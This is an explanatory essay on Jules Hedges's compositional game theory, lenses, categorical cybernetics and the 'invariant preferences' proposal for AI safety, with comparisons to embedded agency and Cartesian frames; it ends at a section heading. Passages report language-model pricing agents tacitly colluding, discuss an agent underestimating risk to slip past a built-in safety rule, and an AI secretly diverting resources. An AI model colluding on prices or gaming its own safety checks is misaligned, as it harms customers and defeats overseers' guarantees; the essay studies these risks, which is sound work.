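# Jules Hedges on compositional formal methods and AI safety

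## What are compositional models of agents and feedback?

Jules Hedges is a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, best known for compositional game theory, a method for building large games out of small ones. In the doctoral thesis *Towards compositional game theory* (2016), Hedges recounts developing almost all of it in two weeks in February 2015, as working code in the programming language Haskell, before writing down any of the definitions. The Foresight Institute's *Jules Hedges* profile lists two organisations Hedges co-founded: the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics (CyberCat Institute), a nonprofit for research and open source software, and 20squares, a startup that does economic modelling for blockchain projects.

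Compositional models of agents and feedback describe processes that run in two directions. For example, a firm enters a market and gets back a profit or loss, or a neural network makes a prediction and gets back an error signal. In a few short statements, Hedges has suggested that such models could support guarantees about AI systems. The extent to which they could depends on what the models establish, and most of them come from economics.

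### Composition and its opposite

Hedges works with category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things join. A category has objects, arrows between them, and a rule for joining arrows end to end, so an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C give an arrow from A to C. Joining three arrows gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is joined first, and every object has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it is joined to unchanged. If the objects are types of data and the arrows are programs, joining means feeding the output of one program into the next. The categories that Hedges uses also let arrows sit side by side, to represent things that happen at the same time.

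A system is compositional if one can understand the whole from its parts and the way they join. Software is mostly compositional. A programmer can use a module of a million lines while knowing only its interface, a short description of what goes in and what comes out. Hedges's thesis mainly emphasises this ability to ignore what is inside a module. An interface helps because it stays roughly the same size as the system behind it grows, and Hedges suspects that having interfaces is equivalent to being compositional.

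Hedges uses "emergence" to mean the opposite of compositionality, where nobody can derive the behaviour of a whole from separate descriptions of its parts. Examples in the thesis include groups of neurons, and pairs of markets that economists understand well until the two interact. Emergence is also common in game theory. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In the version in *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016), both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with 1. A single agent making both choices would cooperate twice to maximise the combined payoff, so the pair does not act as a payoff maximiser even though each player does.

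Hedges's answer is to describe each player by what it would do in every environment that could surround it, instead of what it does alone. Each player's description then already includes the surprising behaviour of the whole, under an environment that contains the other players. Hedges presents this as a way to control emergence, since nobody can avoid it, and concedes that some subjects are hard to describe this way, such as differential equations, the example in the thesis. The descriptions also get larger, because the description of a player with two options must now cover every possible assignment of payoffs to those options.

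### Lenses

The basic two-way process is the lens. In the notation of Hedges (2017), in *Morphisms of open games*, a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of two functions:

- a forward map v : X → Y
- a backward map u : X × R → S

X is the type of the input and Y the type of the output. R is the type of the feedback on the output, and S the type of the feedback sent back to whatever came before. The backward map takes both the original input and the feedback on the output, because the right response to feedback usually depends on the situation that produced it.

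Now let f be a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R), and g a lens from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). Joining the forward maps is easy: x goes to v_g(v_f(x)). The joined backward map sends an input x and a piece of feedback q to

u_f(x, u_g(v_f(x), q)).

This is easiest to read from the inside out. Feedback q arrives at the output of g. The backward map of g takes q and g's input, v_f(x), and returns feedback of type R. The backward map of f then takes that feedback and x and returns feedback of type S.

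For example, suppose f squares a number, g triples the result, and the feedback at each point is a slope, the rate at which the final result changes with the value at that point. If x = 2, f gives 4 and g then gives 12. The backward pass starts at the end with a slope of 1. The backward map of g multiplies this by 3, and the backward map of f multiplies that by 4, twice the original input. The result is 12, the slope of 3x² at x = 2. Here the composition formula reproduces the chain rule of calculus. Backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each layer of a neural network contributed to an error, is the chain rule applied backwards through the layers.

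### Open games

An open game is a piece of a game with inputs and outputs, so that one can attach other pieces to it. Ghani and colleagues define an open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) by four items:

- a set of strategies
- a play function, which takes a strategy and an observation in X and gives a move in Y
- a feedback function (their word is "coplay"), which takes a strategy, an observation and a payoff in R and gives a value in S to whatever came earlier
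- a best response relation, which settles, for each context, which strategies are best replies to which

For each strategy, the play and feedback functions together form a lens. An open game is therefore a family of these lenses, plus a standard for judging strategies.

The context surrounding an open game consists of the history x that reaches the game and a continuation k, a function that gives the payoff following each possible output. This pair represents everything else in the larger game, however many players it contains. This simplification keeps the theory workable, since otherwise describing one game would require mentioning all possible other games.

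The smallest interesting open game is a single decision. A strategy is a function from observations to moves, and in the context (x, k) a strategy σ is a best response when the move σ(x) maximises k. The moves σ prescribes for other observations don't affect this test, which turns out to be important. Players need not be maximisers. Ghani and colleagues also build players who want to match the other player's move, or to differ from it. Pairing one of each gives matching pennies, which has no equilibrium without randomisation.

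Let G move first and H second. A strategy for the joined game is a pair (σ, τ), with σ for G and τ for H. In a context (x, k), the pair is an equilibrium when both of these hold:

- σ is a best response to itself in G, in the context (x, k′), where k′(y) is the feedback that H would return if it received y and its players used τ
- τ is a best response to itself in H, in the context (y, k), where y is the move that G produces from x under σ

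So the rule checks each part in the context that the other part supplies, which is the future for G and the past for H. A similar rule covers simultaneous moves, where each player's context comes from the other player's fixed move.

Ghani and colleagues prove that games built this way have the same best responses as their classical counterparts, and so the same Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The 2016 result covers strategies without randomisation, and in its sequential games, players move in a fixed order and see every earlier move. Hedges has since worked on players who reason with probabilities in *Bayesian open games*, written with Joe Bolt and Philipp Zahn and listed under 2023 on the University of Strathclyde's *Dr Jules Hedges* page.

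### An entry game, worked through

Hedges illustrates *Morphisms of open games* with market entry, a textbook example in economics. An entrant decides whether to stay Out of a market or come In. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it comes in, the incumbent either accommodates, which gives each firm 1, or fights a price war, which gives each firm −1.

The entrant is one open game and the incumbent is another. The entrant moves without observing anything. The incumbent observes that move, and its strategy is a plan for what to do if the entrant comes in. (Strictly, the plan also includes a reply to Out, but that reply doesn't affect anyone's payoff.) Because the payoffs depend on both moves, the full construction copies the entrant's move and carries it forward alongside the incumbent's.

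The composition rule gives the entrant a continuation, in which Out is worth 0 and In is worth 1 if the incumbent plans to accommodate and −1 if it plans to fight. The rule gives the incumbent a history, which is the entrant's actual move. After In, accommodating is worth 1 and fighting is worth −1. After Out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever its plan. There are four pairs of entrant move and incumbent plan to check.

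| Entrant, incumbent's plan | Entrant's check | Incumbent's check | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| In, accommodate | Passes: 1 against 0 for Out | Passes: 1 against −1 | Yes |
| In, fight | Fails: −1 against 0 for Out | Fails: −1 against 1 | No |
| Out, accommodate | Fails: 0 against 1 for In | Passes: 2 either way | No |
| Out, fight | Passes: 0 against −1 for In | Passes: 2 either way | Yes |

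Most people would expect "In, accommodate". "Out, and fight if entered" is more surprising. If the entrant did come in, a price war would leave the incumbent 2 worse off than accommodating, so the threat looks like a bluff. It still passes, and the composition rule makes it easy to see why. The entrant's context includes the incumbent's full plan, and the prospect of −1 keeps the entrant out. But the rule checks the incumbent's plan only at the history that play reaches, which is Out. Every plan earns the incumbent 2 there, so the rule never tests whether the incumbent would want to carry out the threat.

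The theory has this gap because it was designed to reproduce Nash equilibrium, which has the same gap. Game theorists close it with a stricter standard called subgame perfection. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines a subgame perfect equilibrium as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. After In, fighting is worse than accommodating, so the bluff fails this test and only "In, accommodate" remains.

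Compositional versions of the stricter standard exist. In *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games*, Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2017) add an operator that conditions a game on a whole set of possible earlier moves and requires the strategy to be in equilibrium after each of them. The incumbent then needs a good reply to In as well as to Out, so "fight" is ruled out. The same year, Hedges instead used a more flexible notion of solution that includes both Nash and subgame perfect equilibria. Someone still has to choose the stricter test, because a proof that a system is in equilibrium under the 2016 rule doesn't establish what its players would do after a move that nobody was supposed to make. The tutorial also cautions that, in practice, people often play neither kind of equilibrium.

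### From games to categorical cybernetics

In 2019 Hedges proposed and named a wider field, categorical cybernetics, which uses category theory to study control, learning and strategic choice as two-way processes. In the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, Hedges defines cybernetics as "the control theory of complex systems". The field grew around a small group in Glasgow. In *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, Capucci (2023) recalls starting a doctorate there just as Hedges arrived, when Bruno Gavranović was already working on a categorical account of machine learning.

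The three of them and a fourth colleague then set out the framework in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021), which adds a controller to the lens. A parametrised lens takes an extra input, the parameter, from the controller and returns a separate stream of feedback to it. One can picture the process running from left to right with the controller on top.

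The earlier lens, which squares a number and then triples it, can be made adjustable by replacing the 3 with a weight p. With input 2 and p = 3, the output is still 12. When a slope of 1 comes back from the end, the lens now sends back two slopes. It sends 12 towards the input, as before, and 4 up to the controller, because the output changes by 4 for each unit of change in p. If the aim is to reduce the output, the controller can use gradient descent, which replaces p with p minus a small multiple of the slope. With a multiple of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. Capucci and colleagues show that gradient descent is itself a lens, with a forward map that passes the weight along unchanged and a backward map that does the subtraction. Training a network then amounts to attaching one lens to the parameter port of another.

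The same ports appear elsewhere under other names, as Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues set out in slides for the paper:

| Setting | Parameter | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Weights | Slopes for the weights |
| Game theory | Strategies | Each player's payoff |
| Reinforcement learning | Policy | Value of the policy |

Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs on evidence, fits too.

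The controller improved how games are modelled. In an ordinary open game, a decision and the agent who makes it are a single thing. Capucci and colleagues separate them, so one can change the players while keeping the rules. They first attach two independent maximisers to the prisoner's dilemma, and the solution is that both defect. They then attach to the same game a single agent who makes both choices and maximises the sum of the payoffs. The solution becomes mutual cooperation because, with the payoffs given earlier, it adds up to 4, compared with 3 for a lone defection and 2 for mutual defection.

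Most of this needs something more general than a lens. The composition formula for lenses uses v_f(x) twice, once on the way forward and again inside the backward map. An ordinary function gives the same result both times, but a random process could give a different draw the second time, and the feedback would then be for an outcome that never occurred. Optics generalise lenses to cover such cases. During the forward pass, an optic stores what the backward map will need. A lens is the special case in which the process can keep a copy of its input.

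### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The usual setting has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows each action, and a reward for each step. A policy π picks an action in each state. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function V estimates the total discounted reward from each state onwards, and the standard way to improve the estimate for a given policy is the Bellman update:

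V′(x) = (reward in x under π) + β · V(next state).

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, observe that this joins two-way processes. The forward map goes from a state to the next state. The backward map takes the value of everything that follows, multiplies it by β and adds the current reward. V is a continuation, since it assigns a payoff to each state. Attaching one step of the process in front of V gives V′, and attaching a hundred steps gives the estimate after a hundred updates.

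With one state, a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the update is V′ = 1 + 0.9V. Starting from 0, the values are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10, the only value that the update does not change. The distance from 10 shrinks by a tenth with each update (10, 9, 8.1, 7.29), so it takes 22 updates to come within 1 of 10.

The convergence comes from the discount, not the optic. With a discount of 1, the same diagram gives 0, 1, 2, 3, and so on without end. In their later paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024), Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto rely on the classical argument for convergence, which needs finitely many states and a discount below 1. They leave it to future work to find a category that builds in this guarantee. They also settle a question that was unclear in 2022. Improving the value of a fixed policy is an optic, but improving the policy is not, because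 a lens running from a given state evaluates the continuation only once, at the state it moves to, whereas choosing the best action requires evaluating it for every available action.

Dynamic programming, the family of methods that uses these updates directly, assumes full knowledge of the environment. Learning programs usually have only samples, so the 2024 construction uses two-way processes at two levels. One of these processes is the learner's internal model. Its forward map turns a table of estimated values into a policy, and its backward map turns a sample of experience into a correction to the table. The Bellman update is part of the backward map. In the algorithm called SARSA, a sample contains a state, an action, a reward, and the next state and action. If the reward is 1, the table holds 5 for the next state and action, and the discount is 0.9, then the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.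 The algorithm moves the entry for the current state and action part of the way towards that target. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto describe Monte Carlo methods and deep reinforcement learning in the same way, and take this breadth as strong evidence that the approach is natural. That seems fair as a claim about the mathematics, but it is a weaker reason to expect better algorithms, because all of these methods already existed.

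The common form does prove that the parts are joined correctly. Slopes computed layer by layer agree with the slope of the whole network, and equilibria assembled from open games agree with those of the classical game. Reasoning about a large system through its parts requires results like these. But they also hold for systems that nobody should build. If the reward of 1 in the one-state example goes to a machine for doing damage, the value still rises to 10 by the same composition. A safety result needs a further premise about which payoffs or preferences the system has and whether they survive training. Hedges's proposal of "invariant preferences" is meant to supply that premise.

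## How does Hedges think such models could make AI safer?

Hedges's most direct proposal about AI safety appears in the CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, a short blog post from March 2024. The post pitches a research project and contains no theorems or experiments. Hedges wants neural networks whose architecture, the fixed arrangement of their layers and connections, makes them act on preferences chosen by a designer, whatever they learn in training. Hedges models this idea on an established technique for building symmetries into networks.

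### Building a symmetry into a network

A network that looks for cats in photographs should still find the cat if the photograph shifts by ten pixels. One could hope that it learns this from enough examples. Geometric deep learning instead designs the layers so that they can't do otherwise. The condition on a layer f is

f(g · x) = g · f(x),

where x is the data and g is a transformation such as a shift. Shifting the image and then applying the layer must give the same result as applying the layer and then shifting.

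For example, a layer might turn a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂) into (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂). If swapping the two input pixels must swap the two outputs for every image, then a must equal d and b must equal c. The designer therefore builds the layer with two adjustable weights instead of four. The symmetry holds whatever values training gives those two weights, so it holds before training starts and at every step afterwards.

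Symmetries have to be reversible, and many useful computations are not. A program that finds the shortest route across a map throws most of the map away. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, therefore replace symmetries with something more general, called an algebra: roughly, a rule for collapsing structured data into a value. For a list, the rule needs a value for the empty list and a way r to combine a new item h with the result for the remaining items t. A network f that respects the structure must satisfy

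f(h followed by t) = r(h, f(t)).

Adding up a list works like this, since the total is the first number plus the total of the rest. Putting a number on the front is not a symmetry, because it changes the list, but its effect on the total is predictable. Gavranović and colleagues derive recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, from parametrised versions of such rules.

A coalgebra runs in the opposite direction and unfolds a state into behaviour. One example is the Mealy machine, which takes an input and returns an output and a new machine for the next input, and can continue indefinitely. Gavranović and colleagues call the approach categorical deep learning, and hope it will eventually let designers specify what kinds of argument a network may use to reach its conclusions. They describe this as a path to "verifiable AI", but the hope appears in the closing pages of their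 paper, and the paper's results are about known architectures.

### From symmetries to preferences

On reading that paper, Hedges first thought of invariant preferences. Any AI whose output reaches the outside world is acting on it, and Hedges counts ChatGPT as an agent that acts by answering prompts. In Hedges's sense, an agent has preferences if it selects actions that bring about some states of the world and avoid others. This does not require intentions, so even a thermostat has preferences.

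If an architecture could enforce preferences the way the two-weight layer enforces its symmetry, one could prove from the design that the system would conform to them. Hedges presents this static guarantee as the first line of a layered defence, ahead of methods that supervise a deployed system, interpret its internals or constrain it while it runs. Hedges leaves the question of which states of the world are good to the many people already working on it, and offers a "technological missing link" between their answers and the details of a network.

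The main obstacle is that actions optimise a preference, while training optimises a loss, a number that measures error. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text and does not refer to the state of the world. Hedges says the project would have to begin with a deep study of how preferences and losses relate, and points to one existing connection, the softmax function. A network gives each action a score s, called a logit, and softmax makes the probability of the action proportional to e^(s/T). Physicists use the same formula, the Boltzmann distribution, with negative energy as the score and T as the temperature. One can also read the scores as how much an agent wants each action, and T as how carelessly it chooses. With scores of 2 and 1, the agent takes the higher-scoring action with probability 0.731 at T = 1 and 0.881 at T = 0.5.

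This connection has two limits. Scores of 4 and 2 at T = 2 also give 0.731, so we cannot tell from choices alone how strong a preference is. More importantly, the scores are for actions, whereas the preferences Hedges describes are about states of the world.

Hedges suspects that preferences should be coalgebraic, because they describe what comes out of a network, while geometric invariants describe what goes in. The idea has some merit, since an agent resembles a Mealy machine. It takes an observation, returns an action and moves to a new state, so a preference might be a condition on its behaviour over time. But Hedges does not say what the condition would be. The pixel symmetry was easy to build in because it was an equation about weights and inputs, which the designer could solve in advance. Whether an action leads to a good state also depends on how the world responds, which the designer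 cannot determine by choosing an architecture.

### Forbidding an action and forbidding an outcome

Hedges gives no worked example, so this one is invented. Suppose a network chooses among three actions and gives them logits of 2, 1 and 3. Softmax (with T = 1) turns these into probabilities of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. To rule out the third action, the designer adds a mask that replaces its logit with minus infinity. The probabilities become 0.731, 0.269 and 0. Training can still change the first two, but the third stays at zero whatever the weights are, because the mask replaces that logit regardless of its value. This is a static guarantee, and it can be proved in one line.

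Usually, though, the designer wants to prevent an outcome that many different actions might cause. Suppose the architecture blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of causing that outcome. That chance has to be estimated by a world-model, which predicts what actions will do. The proof covers only the estimated risk, so it remains correct even if the model estimates 1% for an action whose true risk is 30%. The architecture would allow that action, and over a hundred uses the designer would expect one accident and get about thirty.

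Hedges raises this problem in the post, writing that invariant preferences can be only as safe as the agent's internal model is accurate. Hedges also worries that an agent might systematically deceive itself for long-term gain, as many humans do. For example, the 5% rule would block a profitable action with an estimated risk of 6%. If the same rewards that train the agent's choices also adjust its world-model, the rule creates an incentive to underestimate the risk, because an estimate of 4% would allow the action.

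### Learned world-models

Hedges is fairly optimistic about solving this. Reinforcement learning researchers have long worked on learning accurate world-models, starting with off-policy algorithms, which separate exploring the world from pursuing rewards. That separation could also help against self-deception, as long as whatever estimates the risk does not benefit from a low estimate. The alternative is to build the world-model by hand, a large part of the plan at the UK's research agency ARIA. Hedges considers that a monumental task and is more hopeful about learning world-models by "provably-accurate RL", but says invariant preferences will be necessary either way.

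This proposal depends heavily on the model being "provably accurate". The convergence argument behind Hedges's own work on reinforcement learning covers only estimates of value, and proving that a learned model of the open world is accurate would be a different and much harder problem.

The preference for learning fits Hedges's wider view of AI. In *Passive Inference is Compositional, Active Inference is Emergent*, a 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges claims to be the only "hardcore connectionist" among their collaborators. Connectionists think that intelligence comes from networks trained on data, and Hedges sees no essential role for the older symbolic approach, in which programmers write down symbols and rules. Hedges uses category theory to shape the networks that produce the intelligence, even though it seems a natural fit for symbolic AI.

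In the same post, Hedges calls deep variational reinforcement learning the only plausible route to artificial general intelligence. This approach combines learning from rewards with neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference. Hedges's long-term goal is to build such a system, if the approach works, so the guarantees would eventually have to cover it. Hedges and a collaborator conjecture that some systems of this family can fail to reach true beliefs even in an unchanging environment, which would be a problem for a guarantee that depends on true beliefs. Hedges also expects that when several such systems share an environment, each will learn a model of the others.

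### Decisions that only look independent

The CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (December 2023) had already proposed studying AI systems that share an environment by simulating markets and supply chains in which AI makes the decisions. The aim is to find out what goes wrong before it happens in real markets and supply chains. The text uses "we" throughout, so it is best read as the Institute's position and not as Hedges's alone.

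The Institute worries most that decisions which look independent may be "secretly connected". Rival firms might buy their pricing software from the same supplier, or all consult the same language model. The Institute would model this with its own software for open games, which lets a modeller switch the algorithm behind each player between an ordinary optimiser, a simple learning program and a large language model. It says its models are a hundred times faster and cheaper to build than conventional ones, though not inherently more accurate, and it wants to use the results to inform regulation.

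The post ends with a more extreme case, in which a single AI with an unintended goal controls many of these decisions. The Institute thinks that an AI could wreck the economy only once, and that humanity would recover. It thinks it would be much worse if the AI slowly diverted resources to a secret goal, and notes that the US government hid its purchases for the first nuclear weapons in far simpler supply chains.

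#### Pricing programs that learn to collude

The Institute's evidence comes mainly from pricing. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues studied simulated markets in which each seller was a program using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. Without communicating, the programs settled on prices above the Nash equilibrium. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that they learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

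The Institute says that "our research" found that this effect vanishes when the algorithms train independently. This appears to refer to *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn. Hedges is not an author of that paper, but has co-written work on Bayesian open games with Philipp Zahn. The three researchers trained pairs of Q-learning sellers together until their prices settled, then matched each seller with a rival from a different training run or changed the market's parameters. Collusion broke down and the sellers played the Nash equilibrium, because each had learned the habits of a particular rival, which didn't help against others.

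The Institute's post leaves out the more worrying half of their result. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the sellers respond only to their own past price and not to their rival's, the programs had to learn simpler patterns, and in some markets collusion continued after the rival changed. They conclude that regulators should look for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms. Firms could do this through a shared supplier, so the full paper supports the Institute's worry better than the Institute's summary does.

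It is less clear how much Q-learning matters in practice. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. Q-learning is also slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that learning took about a million steps in the 2020 study, or more than a century at one price change an hour. But the same paper finds that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn to collude much faster. There is also some evidence from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations that Lee summarises, margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

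#### Language models as sellers

In 2023 the Institute wrote that virtually nothing was known about language models in this role. Lee has since directly tested whether sellers sharing a model makes a difference. Four firms set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, under instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each firm earns 0.08 a round at the Nash price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. If three firms hold the monopoly price, the fourth can earn 0.34 by undercutting them, so collusion is hard to sustain.

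Markets in which Claude ran all four firms captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT firms captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average, as it should have if a shared model were the main cause. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets they combined, and only the mixture of all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with minimal reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently. Still, which models are in the market seems to matter more than whether they are the same.

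Sharing a model can also cause trouble when nobody gains from it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents a choice between two servers. In one test, nine agents each had one job left and one round to finish it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. When all nine saw the same record of a successful request to A, and knew that A's recovery would last, every agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in all 24 runs. B sat idle, so only six jobs finished when eight could have.

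This is a small example of the Institute's secret connection. It is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed, instead of succeeding two times in three. A game-theoretic model in which nine players each choose a best response would therefore have failed to predict it, which is a good reason to use real AI systems as the players, as the Institute proposes. With two other AI models, Ezaki and colleagues reduced the crowding just by giving each agent a different number, without telling it what the number was for.

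#### When one shared agent does better

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compares a single agent that serves every user with a team in which each user has their own agent, across 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. The users always draw on something in short supply. The scores below are for Claude Opus 5, in teams whose agents could message each other.

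| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue of software changes before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

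In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arrange a group order or booking, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. Teams failed in various ways. In the computing setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, an agent often completed the checkout before reading the others' messages.

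The study by Paliskara and colleagues does not show that having one AI behind many decisions is safer. It compared teams and single agents running the same model, so the team members' decisions were already connected in the Institute's sense, yet they still coordinated badly. The single agent did better because it saw every request and had the job of serving everyone. Coordination can also harm others in a market. If the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are rival sellers, the mutual cooperation that a single agent would choose for them is a cartel, which raises prices for their customers. The study also did not include a shared agent with a bad goal, the case that most worries the Institute.

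The gap also depends on the rules. When every clinic agent got firmer booking instructions, the Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, while the single agent had scored 84% without those instructions. This is encouraging for anyone who, like the Institute, models the rules of an interaction separately from its players, although Paliskara and colleagues found their fixes by experiment rather than proof.

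### What became of the proposals

When Hedges proposed invariant preferences, the Institute had no funding for the project. There is no public sign that it has found any since, or that the work has produced a theorem, an architecture or an experiment. In a March 2025 description of its activities, the CyberCat Institute (2025) reports seed money from 20squares and lists several kinds of compositional machine learning among the technologies it is developing, but does not mention invariant preferences. By then, its network had also produced a dynamic pricing engine, with an international airline as a client. The Institute had used airline pricing as an example of an industry where firms share a software supplier. A single client does not make its network a shared supplier, but the Institute now has a commercial link to the kind of product it wanted to investigate.

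Hedges has had a connection to funded safety work through the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a nonprofit that ARIA supports. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, includes Hedges among the people at the lab, but the project ARIA funded there is a programming language for category theory, and its description lists four other researchers. Baez also reports that Symbolica, whose fundraising Hedges had mentioned as a sign of excitement about categorical deep learning, raised $30 million on the basis of the paper and later fired some of its category theorists.

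There is little sign of the simulations either. The CyberCat Institute's *Archive of category 'supply chains'* contains two posts, the original proposal and an April 2024 essay on how knowledge travels through an economy. The title of another post, *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the CyberCat Institute's* Open Game Engine, suggests some work on players that learn.

The CyberCat Institute now describes its mission as developing theory and software "for governing systems that learn and make decisions", under the heading "Governance and control for the age of AI". The recent technical posts on its blog are mostly about a programming language in which every program is an optic. Hedges has supervised a doctoral thesis by Rodríguez Sakamoto (2025), *Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning*. The posts and the thesis both continue the mathematics that Hedges expected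 would be needed for invariant preferences.

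## How does this compare with other theoretical and empirical work on AI safety?

Hedges has compared invariant preferences with two other approaches to AI safety, in about a sentence each. In the proposal, Hedges contrasts learned world-models with the hand-built ones that ARIA planned for its Safeguarded AI programme, and presents static guarantees as a complement to supervising and interpreting trained systems. The proposal does not mention agent foundations, which is research into precise definitions of agency, goals and reasoning as a basis for aligning AI. This section's comparison with that field is therefore an inference from the mathematics on each side, as is its discussion of experiments from 2026.

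### Agents inside the world they reason about

Most theories of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with Alexei, who is playing a video game and interacts with it only through the controller and the screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she wants to change. She is too small to store an accurate model of that world, her own decisions are among the facts she has to reason about, and her parts can change or work against each other. Real AI systems are in Emmy's position, and Demski and Garrabrant think nobody yet understands, even in theory, how such an agent should reason.

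In one of their examples, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it knows its own program, it may be able to work out which it will take. If the answer is $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, and the usual formula for the expected value of taking it gives 0/0. Another version of the agent searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. It can prove that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and so it takes the $5. The proof is logically valid because the agent never takes the $10, and anything follows from a false premise.

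An open game avoids this problem by assumption, because its continuation k gives a payoff even for moves the player will never make. Here k($5) = 5 and k($10) = 10, so the best response is to take the $10. The modeller can write k down because they are outside the game. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent inside the world could work out k for itself, which compositional game theory does not address.

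World-models have a similar problem. AIXI, the standard mathematical ideal of an agent like Alexei, considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer program can produce AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an AIXI agent therefore doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI agent, so theorems that assume it considers the true world don't apply there.

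Hedges's proposal depends on a learned world-model being provably accurate, and Hedges expects AI systems that share an environment to learn models of each other. A machine can't hold a complete model of a world that contains other machines as large as itself, so a proof of accuracy would have to state which features of the world the model represents accurately and show that safety depends only on those.

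### Open games and Cartesian frames

The modeller of an open game also decides in advance where the player stops and the rest of the world begins. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat that boundary as something that can vary. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function

A × E → W

that gives the world resulting from each combination. Each frame is one way of dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's frame looks like this, with the player's own move first and the player's payoff in brackets:

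| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | CC (2) | CD (0) |
| Defect | DC (3) | DD (1) |

Defecting is better in both columns. Now suppose the other player is an exact copy, running the same program on the same information, so only CC and DD can happen. If the boundary stays around one player, defecting still looks better. If it goes around both copies, the frame has two rows and one column, and cooperating is better because it yields 2 rather than 1. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same puzzle about two identical robots, each of which could think it controls one robot or both.

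Open games can express both descriptions, as Capucci and colleagues did by attaching either two agents or one to the same game. Frames add a way to calculate how the descriptions relate. A map from a frame (A, E) to a frame (B, F) has a forward function g : A → B and a backward function h : F → E, which must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F, where · and ⋆ give the resulting worlds in the two frames. For example, take the player's frame above and the frame of a single agent that makes both choices freely, with four rows and one column. Let h send that one column to "other cooperates", and let g send "cooperate" to CC and "defect" to DC. Both sides of the equation then give CC for cooperating and DC for defecting. Garrabrant and colleagues build their definition of a subagent, such as a sales department within a company, from maps like this.

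The forward and backward functions resemble a lens, but they are used to compare one frame, or way of dividing up the world, with another. Frames are the objects and these comparisons are the arrows, whereas an open game is itself an arrow, and joining two open games produces a bigger one.

Frames also represent commitment neatly. In the market entry game, an incumbent that has signed a binding contract to fight has one row left instead of two, and Garrabrant and colleagues would treat this incumbent as a subagent of the one that had not yet signed. In an open game, the modeller would have to add an earlier stage at which the incumbent decides whether to sign. But the definition of a frame doesn't include a standard for judging choices. Garrabrant and colleagues leave that to decision theory, so a frame alone could not have shown that the incumbent's bluff passes the equilibrium test.

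Neither theory determines which boundary is right. This matters for the CyberCat Institute's worry about decisions that only look independent, because nine agents running on one model are neither a single player nor nine separate ones. The agent in any one frame is still separate from its environment, as Alexei is, so frames do not solve Emmy's problem either.

### Where the two fields have met

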